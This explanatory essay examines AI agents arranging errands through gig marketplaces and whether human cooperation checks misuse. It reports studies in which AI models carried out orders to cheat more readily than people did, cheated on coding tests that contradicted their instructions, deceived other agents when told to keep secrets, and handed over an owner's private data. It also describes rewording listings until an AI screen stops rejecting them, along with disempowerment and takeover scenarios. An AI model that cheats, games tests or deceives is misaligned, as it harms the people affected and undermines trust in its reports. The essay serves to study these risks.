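Software now does most of the desk work. In RentAHuman's February listings, about a third of the orders arrived through a programming interface or MCP. Big apps such as Uber and Deliveroo go further and use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli put the number of people who work through apps in the European Union at about 43 million, and say this kind of management has spread from food delivery to cleaning, care work and translation. The 43 million includes people whose app only introduces them to customers, so it is an upper limit on how many are managed by software.

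Work in the street has changed much less, partly because it is cheap. More than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux answered a survey published in March 2026. They worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The apps pay more than that per hour because couriers cover their own expenses, but a machine that can climb stairs would still have to be very cheap to compete.

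An errand can therefore go from the organiser to the courier's phone without anybody reading it, so the courier may be the first person to learn that it exists.

### Telling a machine to cheat

In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues compared how readily software and people carry out dishonest orders. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the roll themselves, and others had a machine do it.

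| How the participant reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it personally | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose the examples that trained the machine | about half |
| Set the machine's goal | 12–16% |

People who trained the machine picked records from an earlier player who had been honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest. People who set a goal chose a point on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". They never had to write down a false number. Most of them cheated, and between a third and a half of the cheaters cheated as much as the game allowed.

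This affects the organiser before any worker is involved. Someone who would never pay a stranger to do wrong might still tell an agent to make as much money as possible, without checking how it does so. In the institute's ride-hailing example, a pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move elsewhere so that a shortage of cars would push up fares. The institute thinks nobody had told the algorithm to cheat. Each driver did something ordinary, and the harm to passengers came from many drivers doing it together.

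The researchers then compared how often people and AI models follow honest and dishonest instructions. Participants wrote instructions in their own words for an AI model and for a human agent, covering the die-roll task and a tax game in which players gain by under-reporting their income. Other people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus for doing what the writer intended. People and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied 42% of the time in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax game, while GPT-4 complied 93% and 61% of the time. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 behaved similarly. The researchers think machines comply more because they have no moral reluctance to lie.

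The researchers also tried guardrails, the instructions and limits meant to stop a model from misbehaving. Some applied to the whole system, and others appeared in the user's prompt. Some encouraged ethical behaviour in general terms, and others named the task and forbade cheating in it. General encouragement did little. An explicit ban in the user's prompt worked best and significantly reduced compliance with requests to cheat, but the researchers don't find that reassuring because a user who wants the model to cheat won't add the ban, and a company can't write a specific ban for every possible task.

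### From dice to errands

These results matter least for errands that look harmless. A request to photograph a shopfront resembles the honest instructions, which people and machines both followed almost every time. Replacing the photographer with a delivery robot's camera would remove a person who was very unlikely to refuse.

People and machines responded differently when the instruction was plainly dishonest. The closest equivalents in the physical world are the desk jobs around an errand, such as opening an account in a false name or confirming a delivery that never happened, which a machine can do by producing text. Breaking into a shop takes a body, and a die-roll experiment can't show how a robot would respond to that order. The stakes in the experiments were also low, since nobody got hurt. Both people and models might refuse more often if they could see a victim.

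The models have changed since then, though not all in the same direction. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports on 600 runs from September and October 2026 of coding tasks in which a test contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, and they pointed out the contradiction in 238. Three other models cheated in 264 runs between them and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72. Nobody had ordered the models to cheat, so the study shows what they do when they can't otherwise succeed, not whether they obey dishonest orders.

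An organiser's agent will also have to answer questions about the errand. *Trilemma* (2026) describes a simulated office in which AI agents worked for different employees and messaged one another. The agents ran on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. With no instruction about secrecy, 38% of the agents avoided deceiving the others, but only 20% to 21% did when told to keep something confidential. If those agents were hiring photographers for a client who wanted discretion, a worker or a marketplace's software that asked about the purpose would often get a false answer.

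Differences between models matter because a burglar can choose the most compliant agent to write his listings but can't choose the model the marketplace uses to screen them. A careful marketplace could use a model that refuses more often than its own staff would. Automating the organiser's side therefore tends to help a burglar, while automating the marketplace's side helps him only if the marketplace chooses its model badly.

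### Cooperation as a check on power

People who want to do harm on a large scale have usually needed a lot of help. A ruler who wants to jail his opponents needs police officers, clerks and guards. A company that hides its losses needs accountants who keep quiet. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, warn the victims or go to a journalist. If machines did these jobs, the ruler would need only the few people who control the machines. On this argument, the need for cooperation has protected people, though nobody designed it to, and automation would remove that protection.

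The die-roll figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a plan has five openly dishonest steps, and the organiser asks one person after another until five agree. At 42% compliance, he has to ask about 12 people, and seven refuse. At the machines' 93%, he makes between five and six requests on average and will probably meet no refusal. Any of the seven people who refused could report what he asked them to do. A machine's refusal leads to a report only if the company that runs it looks at refusals and acts on them.

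If the organiser can't ask again, the gap is larger. The chance that the first five asked all agree is 0.42⁵, or 1.3%, for people and 0.93⁵, or 70%, for machines.

People could also lose influence gradually, without anyone plotting to take it from them. Governments and employers listen to people partly because they need people's taxes, labour and military service, and that influence could shrink if machines supplied these instead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar process, in which people hand over decisions to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back. The paper stresses that handing over decisions isn't enough by itself, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the rules. A marketplace that lets software review its listings can hire a human reviewer next month, so automating the hiring of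 people for errands is a long way from that point.

The need for human cooperation has also been a weaker check than the argument implies. In the crowd-work experiments, about a third of workers copied a real-looking credit card for five cents, and Russia's recruiters have found people to burn down warehouses. Oppressive governments have rarely had trouble finding clerks to do their administrative work.

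Much depends on who owns the machines. When an organiser books a driverless taxi, the taxi company can still see the booking and cancel it. The check has moved from thousands of drivers to one company, which may be more or less careful than the average driver. But no outsider can refuse a state that runs its own vehicles, cameras and payment system. Losing this check is therefore a much bigger worry with a government or a dominant company than with an AI agent that has a $500 budget and has to buy everything from others.

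### Software that reads every order

Reading 10,000 listings a day at two minutes each would take a marketplace's staff 333 hours, the daily work of about 42 people. Software can read them in minutes and compare each one with those from last month. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to review large amounts of documentation without getting tired and to spot discrepancies that would take a person hours to find. They have house buyers and used-car shoppers in mind, but a marketplace could use the same ability to check its customers.

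Software that compares orders could make up for each worker seeing only one piece of the job. By matching locations, it would find every request to watch the same car, even if the client used several accounts. Automated services also routinely record the order, payment and route, whereas a person who runs an errand for cash may leave no record.

Software that reads every order produces many false alarms when few orders are harmful. Suppose one order in 1,000 is harmful, and the software catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 orders, it flags 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so the person who reviews the flags sees about 11 harmless orders for each harmful one.

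That person may stop checking carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review decades of automation research in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that supervising machines wears down the attention and skills it requires. People who keep approving an agent's requests develop "approval fatigue", and many accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related irony of automation, that an operator who rarely has to act is the least ready when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses. Much of their recent evidence concerns programmers who supervise coding agents, but a reviewer with 1,089 flagged errands is in a similar position.

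Software may also miss the harmful errands that people miss. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people asked AI agents that belonged to someone else to list files, transfer data and hand over emails that might be private. The agents often agreed when a request looked harmless, even if closer inspection would have shown that it harmed their owner. The crowd workers who typed the wrong word when the handwriting was unclear did much the same. For software to do better, a marketplace has to give it more than the text of one listing, such as the client's other orders.

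The marketplace's operators also have to want to know about abuse. After RentAHuman's launch week, one person could have read each day's new listings in half an hour, yet obvious account fraud stayed up, so faster software wouldn't necessarily have helped.

### When every check has the same gap

An errand may pass through a marketplace, a payment company and a courier firm, and each may screen it. Suppose each screen misses 10% of harmful orders. If the misses are independent, only one harmful order in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three companies use the same AI model and it misses the same orders each time, 100 in 1,000 get through, and the second and third screens add nothing. Even if only half of each screen's misses come from a weakness that all three share, about 50 in 1,000 get through.

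Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that failures may become correlated when important institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents built on a few models made the same bad choice. This may be an example of such a failure, but the agents were also talking to one another, which could explain why they made the same choice.

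A gap shared by several screeners is worse when someone is looking for it. An organiser can submit a listing, see whether the marketplace rejects it, change the wording and try again. Wording that gets past one human reviewer may not get past another, but if the same model does all the screening, wording that works once will probably keep working, including at the courier firm.

People share blind spots too. The web forum users who vouched for an unknown program in 2010 could have misled thousands of workers at once. But some people who saw the task stayed away for their own reasons, and one suspicious person can warn the rest.

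Companies could reduce the problem by using different models for different checks, or by having staff read a random sample of the orders that software has passed. The random sample would be especially useful because it can turn up kinds of harmful orders that no model has flagged. The same concentration might also help, because an AI company that supplied the screening for the marketplace, the payment firm and the courier could compare pieces of a plan that none of its clients could see together. But it would also hold an alarming amount of information about people's orders.

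### Effects on speed, cost, tracing and scrutiny

Automation affects the four parts of the optimists' claim in different ways.

Automating the intermediaries makes it faster to arrange an errand, which was already fast. The organiser in the 10,000-photograph example waited for people to accept the job, and better software doesn't put a person on the right street. A driverless car or delivery robot would shorten the wait because nobody has to be persuaded to take the job. But such machines do only a few standard jobs, and people already do those quickly. A machine that can deliver a lamp may not be able to ask the shopkeeper when the next delivery is due. The claim that hired labour is slow should therefore stay true longest for odd jobs.

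Automating the intermediaries would also reduce cost only modestly. In that example each attempt cost $28, of which $25 went to the worker. If automation made the marketplace, the payment and the checking free, the bill for 10,000 photographs would fall by $37,500, or 11%, from $350,100 to $312,600. It could fall much further only if a machine replaced the worker too, or if a machine was already passing the shop for another reason. A fleet of driverless cars with cameras might photograph every shop in a city at almost no extra cost, so the cost of some errands could fall quite suddenly.

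Errands that go through established companies should become easier to trace, since automated services keep logs. But investigators would lose human witnesses. Police have learned a lot about Russian sabotage by arresting the people who carried it out, and a delivery robot can't describe the man who handed over the parcel, although its camera might have recorded him. Shahidi and colleagues count hiding one's identity among the ordinary reasons for using an intermediary, and an AI agent can do this as well as a human can. Investigators may therefore have more evidence about the intermediate steps and less about the organiser, especially if the organiser runs the agent at home.

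Automation weakens workers' scrutiny most at steps that a person would recognise as wrong. For errands that look innocent, it could strengthen scrutiny overall, because a worker was unlikely to notice anything and software that compares orders might. That depends on the companies that run the software. Unless the law makes them liable, they have less at stake than a photographer who fears arrest.

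### Rules that keep a person in the chain

The main law that limits this kind of automation in Europe is the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. A directive takes full effect only when each member state writes it into national law, and the deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026.

Under the directive, a person, not software, has to decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract, according to Financiarul's *Termenul de preluare în lege a regulilor UE pentru curierii și șoferii*. Workers can also ask for an explanation of an automated decision and for a person to review it, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If a company directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms can't monitor workers' private conversations or track them off duty, according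 to Human Rights Watch.

These rules protect workers from software by requiring human involvement in decisions about couriers, but they don't require anyone to read customers' orders. A delivery company could follow all the provisions described here and still let software accept every errand. The rules might help indirectly, because staff who review a courier's suspension may hear about a strange job, and couriers can raise concerns with less fear that an algorithm will cut off their income. Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it, which The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* links to better enforcement and traceability.

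It is unclear whether RentAHuman falls under the directive. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that a service is covered if it works at least partly online, a customer requests it, organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of it, and it uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions. It doesn't matter where the company is based, so the person who walked in circles in Porto would count as working in the EU. The last condition is difficult to apply because RentAHuman's customers choose the workers, and if the customer is an AI agent, the automated decision-maker may belong to the customer and not to the platform. The law's drafters were thinking of Uber, and national courts may have to settle who is responsible when a customer's software hires and rejects workers.

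Only four states had passed the necessary laws by the deadline, Zuzanna Stawiska of EUobserver reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). Human Rights Watch had counted three in late November: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth was Lithuania, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), 444.hu's Hungarian summary of EUobserver's count. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Eight states, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November.

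The European Commission can now send the late states a formal warning and later take them to the EU Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing a separate directive on whistle-blowers. Until the national laws exist, couriers in most of the EU will lack much of the promised protection.

The directive could also lead companies to replace the people it protects sooner. Employees with sick pay and a minimum wage cost more than freelancers who earn €4 an hour, so a company would gain more by switching to delivery robots. The provisions above don't prevent that switch.

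### People who repair the machines

Even an errand done entirely by machines depends on people. Driverless taxis need new tyres, and the computers that run AI models need electricity, cooling and spare parts. The parts come from factories that need engineers, raw materials and shipping. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would run on machines that people maintain.

This gives people leverage over AI systems, but how much depends on their job. If 3% of the computers in a data centre fail each year and nobody replaces them, 97% still work after one year and 74% after ten, so a refusal to replace broken computers would take a long time to have much effect. If the electricity stops, the whole building stops as soon as its back-up supply runs out. A few people at a power company therefore have far more leverage than a much larger number of repair technicians.

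They also need a reason to use it. A technician who changes a fan gets a normal work order from a normal employer. She can't tell what the computer is calculating, just as the photographer can't tell why somebody wants a picture of a shop. An AI system with money could pay for repairs as it could for other errands, and most would look harmless because they are harmless.

AI systems' dependence on human upkeep is a better argument against the most extreme fear, human extinction. An AI system that killed the people who maintain it would soon lose its power supply, unless machines could already do all the maintenance, including their own. Running the whole chain from mine to data centre without people is much harder than hiring a courier. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence of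 severe disruption isn't enough. Such an explanation would also have to account for the AI system's need for repairs.

AI's dependence on human workers offers less protection against a loss of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent human disempowerment as an outcome in which people may be alive and even prosperous but have no say in where their civilisation is going. People could spend their working lives replacing fans in that outcome. To use their position as leverage, technicians would have to stop work together, which is difficult when they get their jobs separately through an app and have never met.
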